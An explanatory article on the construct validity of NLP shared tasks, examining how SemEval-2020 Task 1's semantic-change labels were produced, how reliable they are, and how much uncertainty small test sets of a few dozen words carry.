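# Construct validity of NLP shared tasks with few targets and small test sets

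## What is a shared task, and when does its score measure what it claims to?

A shared task is a public competition in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds computer systems to handle human language. The organisers set a problem and give every team the same data. Teams submit their systems' outputs, which the organisers score by a single measure and rank on a leaderboard. Most tasks are named after a phenomenon or an ability. For example, stance detection systems have to tell whether the writer of a text is for or against a person or proposal, and lexical semantic change detection systems have to tell which words have changed their meaning over time.

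The top-ranked system in a shared task has the highest score on one particular collection of words or texts. It may not be the best at the ability the task is named after, and this is hard to tell when the test covers only a few dozen words, a handful of topics or a few languages. Psychologists call this the problem of construct validity and have studied it in their own tests since the 1950s. NLP researchers have borrowed the term and some of the methods.

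### How a shared task runs

*SemEval-2020 Task 1* (Schlechtweg, McGillivray and colleagues, 2020), part of an annual series of NLP competitions called SemEval, shows the usual procedure and many of the difficulties. Participants received texts from an earlier and a later period in four languages, with 156 target words (37 English, 48 German, 40 Latin and 31 Swedish). In Subtask 1 (binary change), they had to decide which words had gained or lost a sense between the two periods. The organisers give the example of the English word "cell", which gained the sense of a phone. In Subtask 2 (graded change), participants had to rank the words by how far the distribution of their senses had shifted. Thirty-three teams submitted 186 systems.

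The organisers derived the gold labels, the answers that count as correct, from about 100,000 human judgments and kept them hidden until the competition closed. They supplied no training examples. Each team could submit ten times without seeing the leaderboard, and its best submission counted. The measure was accuracy for Subtask 1, the share of words a system got right, and Spearman correlation for Subtask 2, the agreement between two rankings from -1 (reversed) to 1 (identical). A team's final score was its average over the four languages. The winners scored .687 on Subtask 1, where answering "no change" for every word would have scored .576, and .527 on Subtask 2.

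Parra Escartín, Lynn and colleagues (2021), in *Towards transparency in NLP shared tasks*, trace some shared tasks back to the 1980s. *Academic competitions* (2023) lists TREC, a series of evaluations that began with text search, among the oldest evaluation forums in computer science. Several other campaigns grew out of TREC. CoNLL, a conference on computational language learning, has run a shared task every year since 1999, and according to *Evaluation-as-a-Service* (2015), researchers kept using some of the resulting datasets as standard benchmarks long after the competition.

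Parra Escartín and colleagues counted 67 shared tasks at three large conferences, ACL, EMNLP and COLING, in 2020. SemEval alone ran 96 tasks from 2012 to 2019, and Wysocki, Florea and Freitas (2020), in *What is SemEval evaluating?*, found that the number of participating teams rose from 62 to 646 over those years. The growth was concentrated in sentiment analysis, which mostly means sorting texts by the feeling they express. Sentiment analysis tasks drew 542 of the 646 teams in 2019, while the number of teams in all other tasks fell from 132 in 2017 to 104 in 2019.

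Researchers use shared tasks mainly because they make results comparable. Before 2020, almost every paper on semantic change used its own evaluation, so nobody could tell whether a method scored higher because it was better or because its test was easier. Shared tasks can also produce results that their organisers did not expect. In SemEval-2020 Task 1, for example, systems that represent each word with a single vector beat newer systems that represent each occurrence of the word separately.

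Competition affects how people work on shared tasks. Parra Escartín and colleagues surveyed the field in 2017 and analysed answers from 167 people who knew what a shared task was. Of those who answered as participants, 66% tended to tune their systems to the evaluation measure rather than to any real-world use, and 40% said they always did so. Several explained that people enter competitions to win. In the same survey, 70% leaned towards reporting their positive results over their negative ones. The questionnaire spread through mailing lists and social media, so the percentages describe only the people who chose to answer. Tuning to the measure does little harm if the measure closely tracks the phenomenon the task is meant to test, but otherwise participants end up working on something else.

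### Constructs and their measurement

A construct is the phenomenon or ability that a test is meant to measure. The idea comes from *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), which defines it as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". The paper's example is a questionnaire whose scores correlate .50 with how much students' palms sweat when an experimenter tells them they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough for someone who only wants to predict sweating. But a psychologist who claims that the questionnaire measures proneness to anxiety has to consider other explanations. It might measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would also sweat. If further studies show that the scores also correlate with friends' ratings of tenseness, but not with career aims or social class, ambition becomes an unlikely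 explanation. Cronbach and Meehl called the web of such expected relations a nomological network, and held that a construct gets its meaning from its place in that network.

Researchers cannot measure a construct directly, so they need an operationalisation, a concrete procedure that turns it into labels and scores. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought this vocabulary to computer scientists, who in their view often treat the construct and the procedure as one thing. In Subtask 1 the construct was the gain or loss of a sense. For the three modern languages, the procedure counted a sense as gained if it appeared at most twice in the sample of uses from the earlier period and at least five times in the later one. Other thresholds could change some labels, even though the words' histories would be the same. Braggaar, Liebrecht and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating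 Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, reviewed 122 studies on evaluating such systems and found a wide variety of constructs and methods, and that the studies did not always report their operationalisations clearly.

A shared task on changes in word meaning involves two measurements. The gold labels measure change in words, and the leaderboard score measures systems by comparing their answers with those labels. An error in the labels affects every score, but even with perfect labels, a system could score highly without using meaning to detect the change.

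A measurement is reliable to the extent that repeating it gives the same result when the thing measured hasn't changed. Jacobs and Wallach cite a New York teacher whom a statistical model rated 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Teaching ability is unlikely to change that much in a year, so the ratings were unreliable. But reliability alone doesn't make a measurement valid. Ranking words by length, for example, would be perfectly repeatable but would provide no information about semantic change.

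*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines the construct validity of a language-model benchmark as the degree to which its score provides evidence for claims about the phenomenon being measured. Validity therefore depends on both the score and the claim. The same score of .527 may be good evidence that a method ranks these 156 words better than chance, but poor evidence that it would help a historian of Portuguese. Jacobs and Wallach also insist that validity is a matter of degree.

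*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares three accounts of construct validity. On the causal account, due to the psychologist Denny Borsboom, the construct must exist and must cause the differences in scores. On the inferential account, due to Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, the evidence must support the conclusions people draw from the scores. Freiesleben prefers the third, Cronbach and Meehl's nomological network, arguing that the inferential account offers little help in working out what a word like "reasoning" means when applied to a language model. The dispute matters less for change in word meaning, which linguists can describe without mentioning any computer system. Under the network view, though, a system that detects such change should also do well on a second set of words labelled by another procedure,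 and its score for a word should not rise merely because the word has become more common.

### Four kinds of evidence

Researchers classify the evidence for construct validity in various ways, but four kinds matter most for small shared tasks. SemEval-2020 Task 1 illustrates each.

A test has content validity if its items represent all the important parts of the phenomenon it is meant to measure. Of the 37 English target words, 33 are nouns, four are verbs and none are adjectives. A high English score therefore mostly reflects performance on nouns, and is weak evidence of how well a system follows change in English vocabulary as a whole.

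Ecological validity is how closely a test resembles the setting in which people would use the system. For copyright reasons, the organisers reduced words to their dictionary forms and shuffled the sentences, and they also removed the punctuation, whereas a lexicographer reads running text. The organisers suspected that this preparation had held back the systems that represent each occurrence of a word in its context, so the systems might have ranked differently on ordinary prose.

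Convergent validity is agreement with other measurements of the same construct. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, placed reliability and validity on one scale, with reliability as agreement between two very similar methods and validity as agreement between two very different ones. The correlation between the systems' ranks on the two subtasks was only .22, although systems that are good at detecting semantic change might be expected to do well on both. The team Life-Language came a close second on Subtask 1 but scored .218 on Subtask 2, far below the winner. Binary and graded change are different notions, and a system may suit only one of them, which weakens this evidence against the task. The low correlation does count against treating "semantic change detection" as a single ability that either score would measure.

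A measure has discriminant validity when it does not agree with measures it should be independent of. Campbell and Fiske's classic case is a 1930s test of "social intelligence". Three of its parts correlated only .30, .23 and .31 with one another, but .31, .48 and .47 with the matching parts of a test of general mental alertness, so there was little reason to think that the test measured a separate trait. In SemEval-2020 Task 1, the property that could be confused with semantic change is polysemy, the number of senses a word has. Graded change correlates between .72 and .75 with polysemy in the English, German and Swedish gold labels. Some correlation is natural, since a word that gains a sense has more of them afterwards, but one this strong leaves unclear whether a good score comes from detecting change or from detecting that a word has many senses.

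### From a higher score to progress in the field

Suppose system A scores higher than system B, and A's makers conclude that the field has progressed. Cronbach and Meehl asked for a "chain of inference" between a test and its construct, and here the chain has four parts. The labels must be correct. A's lead must be more than luck. The two best teams on Subtask 1 were .001 apart, while one more correct answer on the Swedish list was worth .008. The score must reflect the phenomenon rather than something that correlates with it in this test. For a claim about the whole field, the result must also hold for other words, settings and languages.

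A failure at any point breaks the argument, however strong the other steps are. For example, annotating ten times as many sentences will not help if the test rewards a shortcut. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, adds that well-supported steps may still fail to form a chain, because studies can use the same noun for different things. One study might show that a method ranks a chosen list of words correctly, and another that lexicographers save time when software suggests changed words from the whole vocabulary. Both would be about "semantic change detection", but showing that the first study's method makes useful suggestions to lexicographers would still require a direct test.

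*Targeting the Benchmark* (Schlangen, 2020) describes a recurring pattern in which one group publishes a dataset and calls it challenging, others improve the score, and the field moves on. The papers usually don't explain why this is progress, or towards what. Schlangen reconstructs the missing argument as follows. Doing the task requires certain capabilities, which competent speakers have and use, so a system that models the task brings researchers closer to modelling competence in language.

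Each step needs its own support. The dataset has to exemplify the task, which correct labels alone do not ensure. Accurate captions for pictures of giraffes, for example, are a poor sample of image description in general. The task also has to require the capability, which researchers can check by withholding information that the capability should depend on. When they did this with an early dataset of questions about pictures, systems that never saw the pictures remained competitive. Finally, what a system learns from the task should carry over to other data for the same task and to other tasks that require the same capability.

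Schlangen saw rapid progress in scores and real improvement in datasets, but much less study of what success on one task implies for another. The paper is short and conceptual, and it quotes a few examples without counting cases, so it cannot show how widespread the omission is. Schlangen also notes that NLP benchmarks generally provide both training and test data, so a score measures how well a method learns from that dataset. SemEval-2020 Task 1 offered no labelled training data during the competition, but it could not prevent later systems from learning from the gold labels once they were public.

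Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, most of them from 2018 to 2024, for new benchmarks of large language models, and 29 expert reviewers examined the 445 that qualified. Just over half (53.4%) offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to measure, and merely suggesting that the design captured users' intentions better counted as evidence. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. Most papers (78.2%) defined the phenomenon they meant to measure, but the reviewers judged nearly half of those definitions to be contested.

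These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently assessed a random 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged .524, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The shortage of statistical testing is too large to be explained by moderate disagreement among reviewers, but the figure of 53.4% depends more on judgment, and a different team might well have reached another. Language-model benchmarks also differ from shared tasks, whose organisers hide the labels and fix the rules in advance.

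Some disagreement about validity may arise because people mean different things by the task. In *It Takes Two to Tango*, Subramonian, Daumé and colleagues (2023) asked 46 practitioners, most of them academic researchers, how clearly and consistently the field defines eight common NLP tasks. On a scale from 1 to 6, answers for sentiment analysis ranged from 2 to 6. Machine translation seemed better defined, but respondents still thought poorly of the measures used to score it. The paper therefore separates disputes about what a task is from disputes about how to measure it. More data or a better measure can help with measurement but cannot settle what the task is.

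The concept of semantic change is itself open to dispute. In the sample of nineteenth-century German texts, the word *Eintagsfliege* (mayfly) occurs 12 times in one of its two main senses and 45 times in the other. In the sample from 1946 to 1990, the counts are 85 and 6. The word counts as stable in Subtask 1 because neither sense appeared or vanished, but it has a high change score in Subtask 2, .66 out of 1. A system that labels the word as changed is therefore wrong under the Subtask 1 gold labels, even though that answer agrees with the Subtask 2 gold score.

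## How were the words in SemEval-2020 Task 1 chosen and labelled, and can the labels be trusted?

The two gold labels for *Eintagsfliege* differ because the organisers applied two formulas to the same sense counts. Those counts came from dictionaries, human annotators and a clustering algorithm, any of which could have introduced mistakes.

### Choosing the words

The task's organisers, Schlechtweg and colleagues, took texts from two periods in each language. They chose the periods based on how much text was available and which suitable words they could find.

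| Language | Earlier texts | Later texts | Target words | Judgments | Words labelled as changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1810–1860 | 1960–2010 | 37 | 30,000 | 43% |
| German | 1800–1899 | 1946–1990 | 48 | 38,000 | 35% |
| Latin | 200 BC–0 | 0–2000 | 40 | 9,000 | 65% |
| Swedish | 1790–1830 | 1895–1903 | 31 | 20,000 | 26% |

For the three modern languages, the organisers searched etymological and historical dictionaries and listed 100 to 200 words whose meaning had changed between the two periods. One annotator read a sample of 50 uses of each word from each period and kept the words whose meanings differed. The organisers then paired each changed word with one of the same part of speech whose frequency had changed in a similar way, and read uses of it to check that its meaning had stayed the same. For Latin, they took words that the literature describes as changing with Christianity.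 For example, *pontifex* first meant a member of a college of Roman priests and later also a bishop.

The pairing was meant to prevent systems from scoring well simply by tracking how common each word was. The organisers annotated both groups of words afterwards and based the labels on the annotation, not the initial selection. But the selection did limit the kinds of change that were likely to enter the test. Except for unexpected changes among the supposedly stable words, a change had to appear in the scholarly literature and be visible to a single reader looking at about a hundred sentences.

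The organisers also dropped words that annotators often found impossible to judge, or that needed many more comparisons. For example, the published annotations cover 40 Swedish words, but the task used 31. Dropping words upset the planned balance between changed and stable words, and the remaining words are probably easier to label than an ordinary sample of vocabulary.

### Judging pairs of uses

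Annotators read two sentences containing the same word and rated how closely its meanings in them were related, from 1 (unrelated) through 2 (distantly related) and 3 (closely related) to 4 (identical), or answered 0 for "cannot decide". For the English noun *plane*, for example, one sentence describes a father who trusts the aircraft enough to let his only son become a pilot, and another describes rays of light passing through a "perspective plane". The annotators did not have to say whether a word had changed, and for the modern languages they did not need a list of its senses.

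The scale comes from *Diachronic Usage Relatedness (DURel)* (Schlechtweg, Schulte im Walde and Eckmann, 2018), which derived it from the linguist Andreas Blank's continuum. The continuum runs from identical meanings, through the same meaning in different contexts and polysemy, to homonymy, where unrelated meanings share one form. Five annotators rated 1,320 pairs of uses of 22 German words, and the study measured change directly from the average ratings. *Donnerwetter* originally meant only "thunderstorm" but later also became a swear word, so its later uses are less alike than its earlier ones. *Zufall* lost the meaning "seizure" and kept "coincidence", so its later uses are more alike.

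Averages of this kind can mislead. The method found no change in *Presse*, which had come to mean newspapers as well as a printing press, because the new meaning had become so common. Averaging the ratings of pairs that mix the two periods does reveal this change, but it also gives a high change score to *Feder* (feather), whose many meanings occurred in much the same proportions in both periods.

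For the shared task, the organisers therefore grouped the uses into senses so they could count how often each sense occurred in each period. A word with the same mix of senses in both periods gets a low score, however many senses it has. For each word in the modern languages, they randomly sampled up to 100 uses per period and shuffled them, so the annotators did not know which period a sentence came from.

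Two hundred uses make 19,900 possible pairs, far too many to judge. The organisers built a "usage graph", in which each use was a point and each judged pair was a line labelled with its median rating. Annotators judged pairs over several rounds. In the first, they judged about 30% of the possible pairs among a tenth of the uses. An algorithm then grouped these uses into provisional senses. In later rounds, annotators compared each remaining use with a member of every group of two or more uses. They also compared some of the uses that fitted no group with each other, which could reveal further senses. Where two annotators' ratings differed by two or more, a third judged the pair.

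The organisers planned to continue until annotators had compared every group with every other, but they ran out of time and stopped after four rounds, as Schlechtweg, Tahmasebi and colleagues (2021) report in *DWUG*, a longer description of the data.

### From ratings to labels

To find the senses, the organisers subtracted 2.5 from the median rating of each judged pair. Ratings of 3 and 4 become positive weights (.5 and 1.5), which count in favour of a shared sense, and ratings of 2 and 1 become negative weights (−.5 and −1.5), which count against it. The algorithm then looks for the division of the uses into groups, C, that minimises the loss

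L(C) = Σ W(e) over the pairs e in φ + Σ |W(e)| over the pairs e in ψ

Here W(e) is the weight of a pair, φ contains the positive pairs that the division separates, and ψ contains the negative pairs that it puts together. Suppose annotators give uses A and B a rating of 4, B and C a 3, and A and C a 1. Putting all three in a single group has a loss of 1.5, because it joins A and C, which are unrelated. Grouping A with B and leaving C alone has a loss of 0.5, and no other division has a lower loss.

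The method doesn't require the number of senses in advance, and several good judgments can outweigh a bad one. But it has to separate uses into distinct senses, so in this example B and C end up as different senses although the annotators found them closely related.

Each group counts as a sense. In Subtask 1, a word counts as changed if one of its senses has at most k uses in one period and at least n in the other. The values for the modern languages, k = 2 and n = 5, keep a stable word from being labelled as changed because of a few misjudged sentences or an unlucky sample.

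The Swedish word *ledning*, whose meanings include "leadership" and "wire", has four groups of uses. Their sizes are (58, 0, 4, 0) in the earlier sample and (52, 14, 5, 1) in the later one. The word counts as changed because the second group grows from 0 uses to 14, which is above the threshold of n = 5. The fourth group's single later use would not have been enough. Any n from 5 to 14 gives the same label, but with n = 15 *ledning* would count as stable.

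For *Eintagsfliege*, the counts are (12, 45, 0, 1) in the earlier period and (85, 6, 1, 1) in the later one. The second sense has six later uses, too many to count as lost when k is 2, but with k = 6 the word would be labelled as changed. Small adjustments to the thresholds would not change the label in either example, but they would for a word whose new sense occurs four or five times.

Subtask 2 has no thresholds. The organisers turned the counts for the two periods into proportions, P and Q, and calculated the Jensen-Shannon distance between them:

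G(w) = √( ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M) ), where M = ½ (P + Q)

D(P‖M) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the sum over all senses of pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ), which grows as P departs from the average distribution M. The distance is 0 if the proportions are identical and 1 if the periods have no sense in common. *Ledning*, whose main sense falls from 94% to 72% of uses, has a graded change of .34. *Eintagsfliege*, whose first sense rises from 21% to 91%, has a graded change of .66. In Subtask 1, *ledning* counts as changed and *Eintagsfliege* as stable, although *ledning* has about half the graded change.

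The Latin labels came from a different procedure. Latin has no native speakers, and in a trial the annotators had to translate the passages into their own languages to compare them. The organisers therefore asked them to rate how well each use matched definitions from a Latin dictionary. They sampled only 30 uses per period and set k = 0 and n = 1. A Latin word therefore counts as changed if even one use in one period's sample has a sense that is missing from the other sample.

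### Why there are only 156 words

The roughly 100,000 judgments took about 1,000 hours and cost about €20,000, twice the original budget. On average, each word took about 640 judgments and cost €128, so a test of 1,000 words would have cost nearly €130,000.

The organisers could have labelled more words with fewer judgments each, but preferred large and representative samples for a limited number of words. Large samples make it easier to detect new senses, which are the focus of Subtask 1 and often start out rare. A sense that makes up 5% of a word's uses will appear about five times in a sample of 100 but only about once in a sample of 25, where nobody could tell it from a mistake.

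The organisers also tested the procedure in a simulation. They created 40 artificial usage graphs with known senses, and made half of the words change by removing some senses from one period. They then sampled pairs in rounds, as in the real study, and added random errors to the ratings. They compared the resulting groups with the true ones using the adjusted Rand index, which measures how similarly two groupings divide the same items (0 is expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The average was above .96.

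The simulation shows that the procedure can recover distinct senses from a small share of the possible pairs. It can't show that real words have distinct senses, because the artificial words were built to have them. The simulated errors were also random, whereas real annotators may all misjudge the same difficult sentence. The simulated procedure needed five rounds on average to finish, but the real annotators completed only four.

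### How far the annotators agreed

In the first round, the average correlation between annotators' ratings was .69 in English, .59 in German and .58 in Swedish. Earlier studies had reported between .55 and .68. Over all four rounds, the English correlation was only .52. The organisers attributed this to harder pairs in the later rounds, since they had sent disputed pairs back for further judgment.

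The *DWUG* paper reports that where two people judged the same pair, they chose the same rating in 61% to 69% of cases and differed by one point in 27% to 34%. Larger differences made up less than 5%. A one-point difference between 2 and 3 changes whether the pair counts for or against a shared sense, but one between 3 and 4 does not. About half of the pairs had only one annotator, so there was no second rating to check for disagreement.

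Schlechtweg and colleagues examined the strong disagreements about five German words and traced most of them to ambiguous sentences or unfamiliar meanings. For example, one sentence describes a gentleman with the hard stare of an *abgebrüht* haddock. The adjective means "blanched" when used of food and "hard-nosed" when used of people. Both meanings fit here, so more careful annotators would not remove this kind of disagreement.

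The Latin labels have much weaker support. A single annotator judged each word except *virtus*, which four people annotated. Their agreement (.64) is the only evidence of how reliable the Latin judgments are. With a single annotator and a threshold of one use, one misread sentence could decide a word's label.

### A disputed label, wrong tags and noisy texts

Annotators can agree and still be wrong if they share an error or the procedure introduces one. *Transparent Semantic Change Detection with Dependency-Based Profiles* (Phan-Tat, Heylen and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the organisers overlooked a change in the German noun *Seminar*. Its method compares the words that occur in a given grammatical relation to a target in each period. *Seminar* occurred with words for teachers, directors and training schools in the earlier texts, and with words for participants in the later ones. The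 difference was .926 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper concludes that the word shifted from meaning an institution to meaning a course. The gold labels mark it as stable in Subtask 1 and rank it 39th of 48 in Subtask 2.

The rating scale may explain this. An institution and the courses held there are closely related, and if annotators rated such pairs 3, the algorithm would tend to group the two senses together. *Seminar* was also among the three German words that were hardest for competing systems to rank, as one would expect if the label were wrong.

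But a word's context can change without its meaning changing. The same method found a large shift in the English noun *face*, mainly because of expressions such as "face value", "face cream" and "face lift", and the authors consider this an overestimate. The German texts also changed from a mixture of genres to two newspapers, which could have changed the words that appear near *Seminar*. To settle the matter, someone would have to read the sampled sentences and decide whether an institution and a course are two senses or one.

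*Evaluating the Evaluator* (Phan-Tat, Heylen and colleagues, 2026), a second paper by the same group, examines the texts themselves. In English, the organisers attached a part of speech to each target, because a noun may change meaning while the related verb does not. Some of these tags are wrong. In "They sail round an Island without landing", "landing" was tagged as the noun *land*. Similarly, "facing" in "facing and backing" was tagged as the noun *face*, and "strokes" in "four strokes" as a verb. The tagging also missed some uses of target words, and *land* was the worst affected.

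Such errors could affect the labels. If annotators compared a real use of the noun *land* with a mistagged verb, they might well have called the two distantly related, and enough of these pairs would give the noun a sense it doesn't have. Phan-Tat and colleagues do not say how many of the annotated uses have wrong tags, so their examples are a reason to check *land* and similar words but don't show that any label is wrong.

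They also counted errors in the first 100 lines of each collection of texts, using the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash to find possible errors and then checking these by hand. Many errors came from optical character recognition (OCR), the software that turns scanned pages into text. The earlier Swedish sample had 212 OCR errors and the later one had 90. The German samples had 2 and 68, the English ones 7 and 0, and the Latin ones 0 and 1. Sentences that broke off abnormally were most common in the earlier Swedish sample (37) and the earlier English one (19). These counts exclude any errors the model missed, so the true numbers may be higher.

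OCR noise can mislead systems because it differs between the periods they have to compare. A German word may seem to appear near different words in the later texts partly because the software misread its neighbours. The noise affects the labels less directly. Swedish annotators answered "cannot decide" considerably more often than the others, and the organisers suspect that OCR errors were the cause.

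The data are hard to clean up afterwards. In their other study, Phan-Tat and colleagues prepared the texts twice, once keeping the organisers' decisions about which uses counted as targets and once following a modern grammatical parser. For English, their best method's correlation with the gold labels was .277 on the organisers' version and −.008 on the parser's. The gold labels are based on the uses the organisers chose, so a system that identifies the targets differently is partly measuring different data.

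### Annotating the words again

The most thorough check of the labels is *More DWUGs* (Schlechtweg, Cassotti and colleagues, 2024), by a group that includes two of the organisers. The group used new annotators to add two rounds of judgments for the English, German and Swedish words, but did not re-annotate the Latin ones. They also compared the results with dictionary senses and repeated the annotation for some words with new sentences.

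The extra rounds were necessary because the original graphs were sparse. After four rounds, annotators had judged only 2.75% of the possible pairs of uses in German, 2.48% in English and 2.15% in Swedish. The average English word also had two pairs of groups that nobody had compared, and the average German or Swedish word had nearly one. If annotators have judged no pair of uses across two groups, the loss is the same whether the algorithm merges the groups or keeps them apart, so its choice is arbitrary. Where one of the groups comes mostly from one period, that choice can create or hide a change. *Lexical Semantic Change Discovery* (Kurtyigit, Park and colleagues, 2021) used the same scale for further German words and avoided the problem by continuing annotation until all groups of more than one use were connected by at least one judgment.

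The new rounds raised the number of judgments from 40,000 to 63,000 in German, from 36,000 to 69,000 in English and from 24,000 to 55,000 in Swedish, according to Schlechtweg and colleagues' slides. Even so, annotators had judged only about 5% of the possible pairs. The Swedish work also shows that the results depend heavily on who annotates. Agreement among the Swedish annotators was so low at first that the researchers repeated the study with new ones, and they later excluded three Swedish and two English annotators who agreed too little with the rest.

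The comparison with dictionary senses used a dataset from *Sense through time* (Schlechtweg, Zamora-Reina and colleagues, 2024). Three annotators had chosen the best definition for each of 50 uses of each of 24 German words, from a list based on two historical dictionaries. Nineteen of the words were suitable for the comparison. The groups from the usage graphs matched the dictionary senses more closely with each of the first five rounds, and after the sixth the median adjusted Rand index was .81.

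This strong agreement between two quite different procedures is the best evidence that the groups correspond to what lexicographers call senses. But it applies to the extended data, and the original four rounds did worse. The comparison also left out every use on which the three annotators disagreed, so it provides little evidence about the haddock and other borderline cases.

For the repetition, the researchers drew 15 words at random from each language and sampled 25 new uses per period. This gave only 50 uses per word, so annotators could judge 35% to 60% of all pairs. The researchers then measured the Jensen-Shannon distance between the old and new proportions of senses for each word.

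| Language | Average distance, four rounds | Largest distance, four rounds | Average distance, five rounds | Average graded change in the gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | .10 | .28 | .08 | .31 |
| English | .22 | .45 | .19 | .24 |
| Swedish | .19 | .48 | .10 | .16 |

Schlechtweg and colleagues call these distances rather low. The last column, from the original task, shows how much a word's earlier and later uses differ. Two measurements of the same word differ much less than that in German, almost as much in English, and slightly more in Swedish. The comparison is rough, because small samples inflate the distance and the 15 words may not be typical. Still, it suggests that the gold ranking of English or Swedish words with similar scores depends partly on which sentences the organisers drew. In Swedish, a single extra round nearly halved the distance, so much of the problem there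 came from too few judgments.

The repetition is a weaker test of the binary labels. When the two versions had different numbers of senses, the researchers cut the longer list to the length of the shorter. This can remove the rare senses that determine whether a word is labelled as having gained or lost a sense.

*More DWUGs* also tests how sensitive the groups are to error. Running the algorithm a second time on the same original English data gave an adjusted Rand index of only .84. Many uses had median ratings of exactly 2.5 in all their pairs, so the algorithm could place them in any group equally well. When the researchers added random judgments equal to 40% of the data, the graded change scores correlated only weakly or moderately (.21 to .60) with the scores computed without them. In the denser repetition, the correlation stayed above .80 for German and Swedish and above .60 for English.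 An earlier test in the *DWUG* paper was more reassuring, as the groups remained over 80% accurate after random ratings replaced a quarter of the English judgments, but that test used a different measure and did not look at the change scores.

The study doesn't list the words whose labels flipped, so we can't count how many labels were wrong. It plots how well the labels after each round match those after the sixth. For German, it also plots how well they match the dictionary senses. Both binary and graded labels improve as rounds are added. Some of the improvement against the sixth round is inevitable, because the final data include all the earlier judgments, but the dictionary comparison is independent. The study concludes that the original data were "not optimal for evaluation" and that researchers should perhaps reconsider results based on them.

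They also disagree with the organisers' preference for large samples, and think future studies should take fewer uses per word and judge more of the pairs. Three annotators spending an hour each on a word often came close to the original proportions of senses, whereas the original task had taken more than six hours per word. Words with one dominant sense needed the fewest judgments, so annotators could spend more time on the others. But a sample of 25 uses per period can easily miss a rare new sense, which is why the organisers took 100.

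### Do senses capture changes in meaning?

More judgments can make the counts of senses more accurate, but Phan-Tat and colleagues doubt that counting senses is enough. They argue that many uses fall between established senses, and that meaning often shifts gradually as speakers extend a word to slightly new contexts. Change can also be collocational, when a word starts to appear with different words, or constructional, when it starts to appear in different grammatical patterns. A gold label gives only one answer or one number per word, so it doesn't show any of this, distinguish gains from losses, or show what evidence supports it. Comparing only two periods also hides the course of a change. For example, an English sense that arose in 1870 and died out by 1950 would not show up in the test.

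The objection about gradual change applies more to Subtask 1 than to Subtask 2, where *Eintagsfliege* scores highly without gaining or losing a sense. But Subtask 2 also misses change within a sense. According to the group's study of grammatical relations, the Latin noun *dolus* narrowed from any trick to fraud and became more negative. It counts as changed in Subtask 1 but ranks only 29th of 40 in Subtask 2. If annotators see each step of such a change as closely related to the last, the uses may all end up in one group, and the graded score will be low however much the meaning has changed.

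The case for collocational change is weaker, because it is unclear when such a change is a change in meaning. In the English texts, earlier uses of *tree* often mention the tree's size and later ones its location. The same study treats this as a change of topic, since the word still means a plant. That seems right, but the argument relies on the notion of a sense. A benchmark that counted every shift in context would label *tree* as changed, and would no longer distinguish new meanings from new topics.

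Phan-Tat and colleagues acknowledge that sense-based labels give annotators something definite to judge and let researchers compare systems numerically. They propose keeping these labels and adding separate ones for collocations, constructions and areas of discourse, along with tasks in which a system must identify the evidence for a change. Schlechtweg and colleagues even defend the traditional method of assigning dictionary senses directly, because it needs fewer judgments than comparing pairs, usually produces higher agreement, and requires no clustering. They accept that critics have long called fixed lists of senses empirically inadequate, but point out that the alternatives have not solved the problem of low agreement.

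The organisers published the individual ratings as well as the labels, so other researchers can calculate change without dividing the uses into senses. This would preserve the gradual differences that clustering removes, but it would also bring back the problem with *Feder*, which appeared to have changed because it had many meanings all along.

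## How much does a score on a few dozen words tell us?

Even if every gold label were correct, a system's score would depend partly on which words happened to be in the test. UWB, the University of West Bohemia team that won Subtask 1, got 23 of the 37 English words right. On another 37 words chosen the same way, its system could easily have got 20 or 26 right.

### The uncertainty in one score

Suppose a system has a true accuracy p, the share of correct answers it would give over all the words that could have been in the test. If the n test words are a random sample of these, each answer is like the toss of a biased coin. The observed accuracy then varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation, or standard error, of √(p(1 − p)/n). In about 95% of samples it lands within 1.96 standard errors of p, which gives the usual margin of error:

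margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The margin is largest when p is .5. Phan-Tat and colleagues calculated this worst case for each language and found margins from 14.1 points for the 48 German words to 17.6 points for the 31 Swedish ones. They also point out that getting four more English words right, 24 instead of 20, raises the accuracy from 54% to 65%, which looks like a substantial improvement.

The table applies this to UWB. Each accuracy that Schlechtweg and colleagues published corresponds to a whole number of correct words. The last column shows the score for always choosing the more common answer in each language, which is "no change" in the modern languages and "change" in Latin.

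| Test words | Value of one word | Largest margin of error | UWB's correct answers | 95% interval (Wilson) | Same answer every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, 37 | 2.7 points | 16.1 points | 23 (62%) | 46–76% | 57% |
| German, 48 | 2.1 points | 14.1 points | 36 (75%) | 61–85% | 65% |
| Latin, 40 | 2.5 points | 15.5 points | 28 (70%) | 55–82% | 65% |
| Swedish, 31 | 3.2 points | 17.6 points | 21 (68%) | 50–81% | 74% |
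| All, 156 | 0.6 points | 7.8 points | 108 (69%) | 62–76% | 65% |

In every language, the interval for the winning system includes the score for giving the same answer every time.

The table uses Wilson intervals because the usual formula, which estimates the standard error from the observed score, can be badly wrong on small tests. If a system got all 31 Swedish words right, the estimated standard error and the margin of error would both be zero, even though 31 words are too few to show that the system is perfect. A Wilson interval instead includes every possible true accuracy that is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, where the standard error is calculated from that true accuracy. In this example, it runs from 89% to 100%. The centre of a Wilson interval is (k + 1.92)/(n + 3.84), where k is the number of correct answers and n is the number of words. This is roughly what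 the accuracy would be if the system had answered four more words and got two of them right.

A Bayesian interval gives much the same result as the Wilson interval. It starts by treating every accuracy from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then updates on the k correct and n − k wrong answers. This gives a beta distribution with parameters 1 + k and 1 + n − k, and the interval is its middle 95%. For UWB's English score, the usual formula gives 47% to 78%, while the Wilson and Bayesian intervals both run from 46% to 76%.

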